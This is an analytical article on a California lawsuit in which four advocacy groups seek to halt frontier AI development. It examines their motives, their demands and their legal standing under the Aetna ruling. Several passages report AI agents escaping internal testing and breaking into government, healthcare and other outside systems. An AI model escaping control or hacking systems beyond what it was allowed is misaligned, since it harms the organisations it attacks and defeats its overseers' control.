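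### Money and missing records

Irreplaceable calls itself "a people-powered movement" and asks for donations on its website. It does not publish how much it has raised online or name any large donors. A few larger backers probably funded its launch, since a group usually has to pay for a senior director and a professional website before many small gifts arrive, but there is no public evidence of who they are. The group does not seem to be spending heavily on staff, as its careers page lists no open jobs.

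The lawsuit may have cost the Fund little. Lawyers sometimes take cases like this for free, and in California a judge can order losing defendants to pay the winners' legal fees when a suit has significantly benefited the public.

The Fund's first tax return is probably not due until May 2027, and if the Fund normally takes in $50,000 or less a year, it only has to file a short electronic notice with no accounts. Its application for charitable status could be more useful in the meantime. Once the tax authorities approve the application, the Fund has to give a copy to anyone who asks, and the full version of the form includes the directors' names and a projected budget. The application would not identify the donors, and it would cover only the Fund, not the advocacy group.

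## Why did the four groups join, and do they want the same thing?

The four groups jointly said they sued because they think the leading AI companies cannot control what they are building, have more or less admitted it, and will carry on unless a court stops them. They agree less on what should happen after that. Before November 2026, only Public Citizen and Irreplaceable had called for a general slowdown in their own campaigns, and each group had its own idea of what the companies must do before going further.

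### "Defendants must be stopped"

That sentence is a whole paragraph of the complaint. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs support it by arguing that the companies expect their systems to become far more powerful and perhaps to start improving themselves. They say the companies don't fully understand how the systems work, so they have no reliable way to keep them from causing harm. They also argue that today's models are "the least capable they will ever be" and already break into computers, so more capable models will do more damage.

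The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that control will not improve along with capability. A better model may also follow instructions better, and the companies spend a lot of money trying to make that happen. The July escape suggests that OpenAI's safeguards had fallen behind its models by then. The plaintiffs need to show that this gap is growing, and the escape doesn't show whether it is.

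The injunction would also leave the models that caused these incidents in use. Even if a judge granted everything the groups want, an agent like the one that got into the Australian healthcare database could try again. The groups are using the incidents as evidence of what later models might do.

Their other stated reason is that nobody outside the industry regulates it. Reuters quotes them as writing that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". All four can easily agree on this. Heat Initiative learned over three years that asking Apple to search iCloud was not enough to make it do so, and Public Citizen has distrusted corporate promises since 1971.

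Some people may suspect that the groups also want attention and new supporters, and they would get some of both even if they lost. The lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, also benefits, because a national case is good advertising for his new firm. Platkin was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026, according to Swenson, and the firm focuses on civil litigation and holding technology companies to account. These benefits don't mean the groups' fears are insincere.

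### Children, jobs and break-ins

The groups came to the case with different worries. Irreplaceable starts with jobs, children's safety and electricity bills before accusing executives of building a doomsday machine. The Alliance for Secure AI's early open letter, which The Petition Site's *Demand Transparency and Accountability in AI Now* promoted, covered concerns ranging from the automation of office work to geopolitical risk. The first question the Alliance wanted the public and policymakers to ask was how to protect critical infrastructure, which looks like a good question now that AI agents have broken into government systems.

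This table compares what the groups were asking for before they sued:

| Group | Harm it put first | What it wanted before companies went ahead | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Harm to consumers, workers and democracy | Government safeguards, including outside testing and official oversight | Legislation, pressure on regulators, lawsuits |
| Heat Initiative | Sexual exploitation and other harm to children | Proof that a product is safe for children | Public campaigns against single companies, some lawsuits |
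| Alliance for Secure AI | Loss of control over AI, along with lost jobs | Standard safety tests before and after release | Advertising, then state and federal laws |
| Irreplaceable | Lost jobs, harm to children and higher bills | Binding federal rules, including a ban on AI that threatens humanity | A mass movement that wins legislation |

Of the four groups, Heat is the furthest from its usual subject, children, because none of the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful is about them. None is about jobs or electricity bills either, so Irreplaceable has also left its most popular complaints out of the case.

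The states that sued OpenAI stayed closer to Heat's concerns. Florida says ChatGPT gave information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. The eight states that sued in October say it coached people, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. Those states also want a judge to restrict self-improving models, so one lawsuit can cover both child safety and runaway AI. If Heat mainly wanted a court to hear about children, supporting one of those cases would have made more sense. Its decision to join this one suggests it takes the larger danger seriously, or at least trusts the groups that do.

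### When could development start again?

California judges can change or lift an injunction if the facts or the law change enough. A company could return to court with a reliable way to control its AI, or all the companies could return after Congress passed a law. But the four groups might disagree about whether the control method or the law was good enough.

Suppose the companies offered to settle by letting independent experts test every new model and a public agency block its release. Public Citizen asked for something close to this in the summer of 2026, and the Alliance's *Our Priorities* page calls for testing before and after deployment, so both would have trouble refusing. Heat would probably want tests of how the models interact with children, which the companies could add cheaply.

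Irreplaceable would be the hardest of the four to satisfy. It wants "a legal wall against developing AI that puts humans and the planet at risk", and a test before release comes too late because the company has already built the model. The July escape supports its position, since the agents got out during internal testing. Each plaintiff can settle its own claims, so Irreplaceable could continue the lawsuit after the other three had settled.

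All four groups have put more effort into legislation or public pressure than into seeking court orders, at least on AI. Public Citizen has written model state laws and fought bills it thought would weaken existing rules. One was Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations. Public Citizen said in September 2025 that the bill would put public safety "on the chopping block". Irreplaceable and the Alliance also want federal laws, so the injunction makes most sense as a way to freeze frontier AI until Congress passes one.

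### What three of them signed in March

Three of the four plaintiffs had already signed a common list of demands. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, carries the logos of Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), whose lawyer Tyler Whitmer now represents the plaintiffs, also signed it.

Irreplaceable's logo is not among the 42 at the top of the declaration's website. That probably means little, since there is no sign the group was operating publicly in March.

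The other signatories include groups as varied as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. Ben Cumming, head of communications at the Future of Life Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Public Citizen founder Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing.

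Part of the declaration is close to what the plaintiffs now want. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until the public clearly supports it. It would also forbid systems designed to improve themselves autonomously, which resembles the second half of the injunction. So Heat and the Alliance had endorsed some kind of halt eight months before they sued, even though in their own campaigns they were asking for tests.

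The injunction, however, would stop a company from releasing even a somewhat better model next month, which the declaration would allow as long as the model was not superintelligent and could not improve itself. The declaration also requires public support as well as evidence of safety before work can resume, a condition few technologies have had to meet.

The signatures are limited evidence that the signatories want the same thing. The Inquirer noted that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. A teachers' union may have signed out of concern for classrooms, and a Christian group out of concern for family life. Signing a declaration is also much easier than suing five of the most powerful companies in the world, and few of the other signatories joined the lawsuit.

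Two of the plaintiffs had also worked together in court. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had challenged a California law that makes AI developers publish information about their training data, arguing that consumers had no real interest in the information. LASST organised a brief in which outside groups advised the judge in support of disclosure. Both Heat and the Alliance joined it, according to 01net's *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public’s Right to Know*. The coalition argued that every other industry has to provide basic transparency and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, has never prevented this.

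LASST may therefore have brought some of the plaintiffs together. It signed the declaration with three of them, wrote to a court with two and now represents all four. But the groups work in a small field, and Public Citizen and the Alliance could easily have met while both were fighting the proposed ban on state AI laws. It is harder to guess how Irreplaceable came to join.

### What the groups get from each other

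Public Citizen brings the most obvious advantages. Its name is famous, even among reporters who have never heard of the Alliance, and it has hundreds of thousands of supporters. It also has half a century of experience in bringing lawsuits, although it is relying on outside lawyers for this one.

Heat brings parents and abuse survivors, whose stories are easier to understand than a forecast about recursive self-improvement and hard for politicians in both parties to ignore. In return, Heat can confront Google, Meta and the maker of Grok in one case, with partners who know more about how frontier models work.

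The Alliance is useful because it can talk to Republicans. Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, told International Business Times in 2025 that it was building relationships with both conservatives and liberal activists. Without the Alliance, the plaintiffs would look like a progressive coalition suing during a Republican presidency. Joining is riskier for Steinhauser than for the other plaintiffs, because many of his conservative contacts opposed federal preemption so that states could decide, and they may not like a California judge deciding for everyone.

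Irreplaceable could give the other groups a mass movement, but in November 2026 that movement was still mostly a plan. For now, it relies more on the older groups' reputation than they do on its supporters. It hopes to recruit workers, teachers, nurses and faith leaders, who would have little to do if the campaign were only a lawsuit. If the group grows, it could put public pressure on Congress.

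All four groups would benefit if the case reached discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The companies' internal reports on escapes and failed safeguards would help anyone who wanted Congress to act. Companies usually ask judges to keep such material confidential, so the public might see only part of it. Still, the documents could be more useful to the groups than the injunction, which they may well not get.

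### Would it help China?

The argument about China comes mainly from the Trump administration. Reuters reports that the administration has avoided large-scale AI regulation because it fears harming America's ability to compete with China, though Swenson adds that Trump has expressed openness to more guardrails. The administration was objecting to regulation in general, not to this lawsuit, but its argument applies more strongly to a freeze, which is stricter than almost any regulation.

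The plaintiffs warn that an AI that improves itself could become impossible for humans to control or even understand. If they are right, a Chinese company that built such a system first would gain nothing, because it could not control the system either. Neither China nor the United States should then want to build one.

That is a good reason to stop only if both countries do. If an uncontrollable AI would endanger everybody, it would not matter much to someone in San Francisco whether it was built across town or in Beijing. The freeze would not remove the danger, but it would delay it somewhat, since Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and might slow down without new ones.

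Two months before the lawsuit, Steinhauser called for an agreement between the United States and China, which would do more. It is unclear whether the injunction would help to get one. China might see that America was serious and agree to limits of its own, or it might decide to offer nothing because an American court had already given it what it wanted. This is a particular problem for the Alliance because its priorities page lists "U.S. leadership" among the things that depend on getting AI policy right.

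American developers outside the case are a smaller problem. If engineers and investors moved to a sixth company, the plaintiffs could sue that one too, and a first victory would make the next lawsuit easier. They have no comparable way to reach a laboratory in China, and no objection to the freeze is harder for the coalition to answer than this one.

### Should a judge decide?

In an earlier federal case brought by a plaintiff from Hawaii, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the claims, arguing that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president rather than the courts. The plaintiff described this argument in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* and replied that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to "this president or this Congress", which had done nothing to regulate AI.

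That reply is weaker than it looks, because disliking the people in office is not much of a reason to give their job to a judge, and voters chose a different Congress in November 2026. The four groups' complaint about self-regulation gives a better reason. While Congress does nothing, the companies make the decision, and nobody elected them either. For centuries, courts have also ordered people to stop dangerous activities without waiting for a law about each new machine.

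Bot Mutiny lists several regulatory investigations from the autumn, which help the companies a little. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. On 14 October it reportedly demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. The European Union's AI Office also questioned both companies about agents that had hacked outside organisations. The defendants can argue that experts are already looking into the problem, but the plaintiffs can reply that asking for documents does not stop anyone from training a model.

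The case for leaving the matter to Congress gets stronger the longer an order would last. An order stopping the companies for six months, until they had fixed a specific failure, would be fairly familiar. An open-ended limit on what five companies may invent would be a decision about the whole economy, and a legislature is better placed to hear from everyone it affects. Hetzscholdt, who regards the plaintiffs' existential claims as speculative, thinks the case strengthens the argument for mandatory independent audits and stricter controls on autonomous agents, whatever happens in court. Legislators could adopt both without accepting the freeze.

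### The cost of waiting

Some people think AI companies are already going too slowly. The antitrust lawsuit filed in September accuses all the developers in this case except Meta of coordinating to slow down. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. They pay every month for a product they expect to improve, so a slowdown gives them less for their money. The injunction the nonprofits seek would have the same effect on subscribers, but more openly.

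Avoiding even a slight chance of extinction is worth disappointing subscribers. The serious harm from a delay would be that medicines and other discoveries arrive late. Irreplaceable itself says it wants AI that speeds up science. Researchers could keep using today's models, which partly answers this concern, and Public Citizen argued in 2023 that a pause only postpones benefits while some harms are permanent. But a postponed benefit can also be a permanent loss, because someone who dies a year before a cure arrives never receives it.

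How much this matters depends on how long the freeze lasts and how likely a catastrophe is. A one-year delay would be easy to justify if Dario Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that things go very badly were even roughly right, but a ten-year delay to avoid a remote danger would be much harder to defend.

The antitrust case also points to an advantage of a court order. Some of the companies' chief executives have said they would support slowing down, but competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product risk breaking the law. They would not be conspiring if they were all obeying the same court order, so an executive who sincerely wants to slow down but is afraid to do it alone might privately be glad to lose this case.

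### Does talk of extinction crowd out everything else?

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) raises a different objection, to the whole way of thinking behind cases like this one. AlgorithmWatch is a Berlin nonprofit that studies how automated systems affect people. It argues that a focus on human survival can seem neutral, since hardly anybody favours extinction, but draws attention towards "imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers". In its view, immediate harms get less attention because they are harder to quantify, and the focus also lets powerful people avoid democratic questions that have no technical answer.

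AlgorithmWatch's criticism fits some of the plaintiffs' material well, such as Amodei's 25 per cent, a large hypothetical number that nobody can check. It fits the rest badly, because the break-ins of 2026 were real and happened after the criticism was published. The plaintiffs also write that today's models are already breaking the law and causing harm, so they are not asking the court to rely on the distant future alone.

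Public Citizen took much the same view in 2023, when it asked for a pause because of present harms. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that is not part of the lawsuit, has since argued that there is no need to choose between present and future harms. The group's director, Evan Greer, called for strict regulation in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), to hold companies accountable for the harm they have done and prevent future harm.

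A law could do both, but the injunction would mostly do the second. It would not make chatbots already on sale safer for teenagers, so Heat will have to keep working on that separately, with the staff time it has left after the lawsuit.

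## What must the groups prove they lost in order to sue?

Each group must prove that it lost money or property because of the practices it wants to stop. The amount can be small, but the loss has to be the group's own. The risk of human extinction doesn't meet this requirement, however good the evidence for it, because nobody has lost money or property to a disaster that hasn't happened.

Lawyers were already sceptical in September 2026 that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. The four groups are trying to get around this by claiming a more ordinary loss. Swenson reports that they had to take resources away from other planned work to deal with the immediate dangers of the companies' models. Lawyers call this diversion of resources. If a group pays someone to work on health policy and she spends September on runaway AI agents instead,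 the group has paid for health work it did not get.

### The rule since 2004

California used to let anyone sue under the UCL on behalf of the general public, even if the practice hadn't hurt them. Critics said some lawyers took advantage of this by suing small businesses without a client who had been harmed. In November 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which limited who could sue.

The limit is now in section 17204 of the Business and Professions Code. *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc* (2023), written by Justice Kelli Evans, is the California Supreme Court's main ruling on how the limit applies to organisations, and it explains each requirement. A private plaintiff must have suffered an "injury in fact", a phrase from federal constitutional law that means a concrete harm to that particular plaintiff, which has happened or is about to happen.

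The plaintiff must also have lost money or property. This is stricter than the federal rule, which accepts some noneconomic harms. But any nontrivial loss is enough, and the plaintiff doesn't have to put an exact figure on it.

Finally, the loss must be "a result of" the practice the plaintiff is challenging. A group cannot use a loss that had some other cause, even if that cause was something else the company did.

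The simplest way to meet these requirements is to have bought something because the seller lied about it. None of the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful is false advertising, so that route doesn't suit this case. But the plaintiffs don't need to have been customers. Aetna argued that only people who had done business with a defendant could sue it, citing criticism in Proposition 64's introduction of people who sued companies they had never dealt with. The court disagreed because the voters did not put that condition in section 17204 itself.

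An organisation also cannot rely on its members' losses. In 2009 the California Supreme Court ruled against unions that had sued only on their members' behalf. If an AI agent emptied the bank account of a Public Citizen member, she could sue over the loss, but Public Citizen could not. Its hundreds of thousands of supporters therefore do not help it show a loss of its own. Federal law, by contrast, sometimes lets an association sue for its members.

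Organisations struggled to get past this barrier before 2023, according to *California Supreme Court Rules on Unfair Competition Law*, a note on the Aetna ruling by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### The doctors and the insurer

The Aetna case began with a dispute over referrals. Aetna, a health insurer, had a network of doctors who treated its customers at agreed rates. In 2009 it began warning doctors who referred patients outside the network, and it could take further action if they continued.

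The California Medical Association, which dates from 1856 and has more than 37,000 members, heard about this from doctors in 2010. It thought Aetna was interfering with their medical judgement. Aetna said it was only encouraging doctors to use providers in its network, partly because some doctors had been sending patients to facilities they had a financial interest in.

The association's chief lawyer estimated that its staff spent 200 to 250 hours on the problem. They investigated the policy so they could advise doctors and the public, wrote a three-page guide, dealt with Aetna on doctors' behalf and asked two state regulators to step in. At least some of that time would otherwise have gone to other work for members.

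In July 2012 the association sued for an order to stop the policy. Aetna replied that the policy applied to doctors and that the association had lost nothing because of it. The trial judge agreed, and so did the Court of Appeal, which reasoned that the association had not lost anything by helping doctors because that was its normal job.

The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in July 2023. Justice Evans wrote that staff time has economic value even when salaried employees would have earned the same anyway. An organisation that takes on a new problem has to take hours from another project or hire more people, and either one has an economic cost.

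Aetna also argued that the association had caused its own loss by choosing to fight. The court answered that Aetna could easily have foreseen that doctors would turn to the state's most prominent medical association and that the association would help them.

But the ruling covers only organisations that had a genuine mission before the dispute, and the practice must threaten that mission. Money spent on the UCL lawsuit, or on preparing for it, does not count, because otherwise any group could meet the requirement by hiring a lawyer. A bail agency lost an earlier case for this reason, after it claimed the cost of gathering evidence against an unlicensed rival.

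The justices decided only that the association's evidence was good enough to go to trial, not that the association had definitely met the test.

### An invented example

Imagine a consumer group that has existed for ten years. After several AI agents break into online services, worried members start calling. Its staff spend 200 hours helping them secure their accounts and complain to the companies. Later the group decides to sue, and the staff spend another 100 hours preparing the legal complaint. Each hour of staff time costs the group $50.

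| Work | Hours | Cost | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping members after AI incidents | 200 | $10,000 | Yes, if the staff would otherwise have done other useful work |
| Preparing the complaint | 100 | $5,000 | No |

The group can use only $10,000 of its $15,000 loss to sue. If it had worked only on the complaint, it would have no usable loss.

The loss only entitles the group to bring the case. It would not get the $10,000 back.

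Some hours would be harder to classify. If an employee spent a week documenting the break-ins, first to advise members and then to supply facts for the complaint, the companies would say she was gathering evidence all along. Unpaid volunteers' hours would also be a problem, because the Aetna ruling was about paid staff.

### The stricter federal view

Eleven months after the Aetna ruling, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024). Doctors and medical associations that opposed abortion had challenged federal decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The associations said the decisions had forced them to spend money on studies, petitions and public education at the expense of their other priorities.

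All nine justices ruled against them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it opposes.

Kavanaugh distinguished the case from Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), which other courts had used for decades to accept diversion of resources as grounds to sue. The organisation in Havens helped people in Richmond, Virginia, to find housing. A property company lied to the organisation's Black tester about which flats were available, which directly interfered with its counselling service. Kavanaugh compared the organisation to a shop that had received defective goods from a manufacturer.

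Under that approach, most of what the four groups have done about AI would not count, because it consists of reports, letters, advertisements and press statements. Even the 200 hours in the invented example could be challenged, because although helping members is a service, more demand for a service is not quite the same as interference with it.

It matters that the groups sued in a California court because the federal limits come from the part of the US Constitution that governs federal courts, and state courts can set their own limits. A judge in San Francisco has to follow the Aetna ruling unless the California Supreme Court changes it.

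Proposition 64 referred explicitly to the federal standard for injury, and Evans relied partly on federal decisions that had followed Havens. The companies can therefore argue that the US Supreme Court has since narrowed that standard and that California's should narrow with it. The plaintiffs can reply that voters adopted the standard in 2004, when federal courts read Havens more broadly, and that Proposition 64 took only the injury requirement from federal law and has its own test of causation.

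The companies would probably gain little on this point by moving the case to federal court. To get it there, they would have to argue that the groups have federal standing. If a federal judge decided that the groups didn't, the judge would usually send the case back to San Francisco, where the Aetna ruling applies.

### What each group can claim

Public reports give few details about the losses. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable claims to have shifted resources from other work to AI risks, while Swenson describes the claim for all four groups together. Neither says how much time or money was shifted, or which projects suffered. General claims may be enough at first, because a judge deciding an early request to dismiss a case normally assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true. The groups will need evidence after that, and until they produce it, their public work is the best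 guide to what they might be able to prove.

Public Citizen seems to have the strongest case for standing. It has protected consumers since 1971, so it clearly didn't invent its mission for this case. After the July escape it asked for hearings and emergency powers, and in September it called for civil and criminal investigations. These appeals resemble the medical association's request to regulators.

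It also resembles the work of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose 2015 case the Aetna ruling cited with approval. The fund had campaigned for California's ban on selling foie gras. When it learned that a restaurant in Napa was still serving foie gras, its staff put aside other projects to investigate and to press local officials to enforce the ban. The Court of Appeal accepted that staff time as a loss.

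Much of Public Citizen's other work on AI would not help it prove a loss, because that work did not respond to the practices it is now challenging. Its four letters about OpenAI's charitable status were about the company's structure, and its complaint about Sora 2 was about fake videos. It also could not count its sister foundation's spending.

Heat Initiative's mission of protecting children online is genuine and predates the July escape, but it is hard to connect to this lawsuit. An attack on Hugging Face doesn't obviously interfere with that mission, and a company could not easily foresee that a child safety group would respond to one. Heat has worked on Grok's sexual images and Character.AI's chatbots, but neither has much to do with self-improving or escaping AI. Its best evidence would be work it had to do for families because of an autonomous attack, or because a model did something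 its developer couldn't control, but nothing in its public record clearly fits.

The Alliance for Secure AI, by contrast, has campaigned about AI from the start. Its work fits the subject of the lawsuit very well, perhaps so well that a loss would be harder to prove. Its website tracking lost jobs probably wouldn't help, because the plaintiffs aren't suing over layoffs. Time spent explaining the July escape to officials would be better evidence.

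Irreplaceable has the weakest claim of the four. It is so new that the companies will ask what other work it could have put aside. It could answer that it had planned to organise people around data centres and electricity bills, and that the incidents of September and October forced it to change those plans. Its five-year plan also helps, because it doesn't mention lawsuits, which suggests the group wasn't created just to sue. But the plaintiff is the Irreplaceable Education Fund, which would need records of its own spending, separate from the advocacy group's.

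Dates will matter for all four groups. The medical association worked on Aetna's policy for about two years before it sued. The four groups sued about four months after the July escape and must have spent some of that time preparing the case. The companies can ask for timesheets and for the date each group first thought about suing. Anything a group spent after that date will look suspicious, even if it would have done the work anyway.

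### Can a group lose money by doing its job?

The Alliance and Irreplaceable exist to warn people about AI, so it seems odd to call their work on AI a loss.

The Aetna ruling weakens this objection. The Court of Appeal had relied on much the same idea when it ruled against the medical association, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Spending must serve the organisation's mission to count, so serving the mission can't disqualify it. The ruling also requires the group to take time from other projects, but it doesn't require those projects to be on a different subject. If the Alliance had planned to spend August on export controls and spent it on escaped agents instead, it gave up work it wanted to do.

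Still, the Alliance has to show that its staff would have done different work if the escape had not happened. The companies will say that it already planned to warn the public about dangerous AI, and that the escape only gave it a better example. If its staff would have spent the same hours on the same kind of advertisements and interviews anyway, it lost nothing. Old work plans, budgets and postponed projects would be much better evidence than a general statement that AI incidents took up staff time.

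Any attention or donations the incidents brought the group probably don't cancel its loss. In an earlier California case, pharmacies could sue over inflated drug prices even though they had passed the cost on to their customers.

A more serious difficulty is that these two groups mostly try to persuade people, whereas the medical association also gave its members practical help. A federal appeals court once refused to recognise a loss when the only threat was to an organisation's advocacy, though it later doubted that advocacy could be clearly separated from other work. Evans mentioned both decisions in a footnote and didn't have to choose between them. The foie gras case favours the plaintiffs, but the group in that case was trying to get officials to enforce a specific ban, and California has no ban on building superintelligence.

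### One loss, five companies

The groups also have to connect their losses to each company they sue. Suppose that, in the invented example, 150 of the 200 hours were about OpenAI's agents and the other 50 were about Anthropic's. The group would have lost $7,500 because of OpenAI and $2,500 because of Anthropic. It would have lost nothing because of Meta, so it could not sue Meta.

The incidents that Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs describe at the start of their complaint involved only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which is a problem for their claims against the other companies. Those companies may have had incidents too, but a group cannot have spent staff time responding to an incident it didn't know about. Swenson's summary refers to harms from "each of the companies'" models, so the lawyers seem to have anticipated this objection.

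Some of the groups have spent time on the other three. Public Citizen wrote to the White House about Grok, and the Alliance accused Meta of failing to protect children. But that work concerned bias, sexual images and harmful conversations, while the lawsuit is about AI that nobody can control.

The plaintiffs' best answer is their argument, reported by EconoTimes, that competition pushes developers towards more capable systems. If OpenAI took risks because Google and Meta were close behind, a group that responded to OpenAI's failure was partly responding to what Google and Meta had done. A judge may find this link too indirect, even if it is reasonable as economics. The plaintiffs would do better with proof that their staff worked on the dangers of frontier AI in general, including the models of all five developers.

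One group with a valid loss caused by a company would probably be enough to keep that company in the case, since all four groups want the same order. But if none of the groups could show a loss caused by Google, Meta or SpaceXSI, the judge could freeze only OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three could then continue the race and overtake them.

### Is this a loophole?

The companies can make a good case that it is. Voters passed Proposition 64 to stop people with no injury of their own from suing for the public. Four groups decided that AI was dangerous, spent money saying so and now call that spending an injury. Almost any campaign group could do the same to any company it disliked. The US Chamber of Commerce gave a similar warning in the Aetna case. In its example, a lawyer who wanted to sue travel agencies for leaving licence details off their websites could found a group for "transparency"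 in travel, hire one employee and have that person write to the agencies for a few weeks. Latham & Watkins also thought the ruling might bring many more lawsuits.

The scope of the order sought makes this argument stronger. The medical association wanted to end one insurer's policy on referrals, whereas losing a few thousand dollars' worth of staff time could be enough to let these groups sue for a limit on what five of the world's most important companies may invent.

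The plaintiffs can reply that the California Supreme Court has already considered the danger of abuse, and thought that a group with a vague mission and a "brief stint of advocacy" would struggle to prove a real loss. That is a concern for Irreplaceable, but hardly for Public Citizen. The size of the order is also a separate question from whether the groups can sue. California lets a plaintiff with a small loss seek an order that mainly benefits the public, and the judge can refuse one that goes too far.

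The plaintiffs have the better argument under current California law, at least for Public Citizen's claims against OpenAI. The companies' argument is a reason to change that law, which a trial judge cannot do.

A ruling that none of the groups had proved a loss would not make the five practices lawful, and California's attorney general could bring the same claims without proving one.
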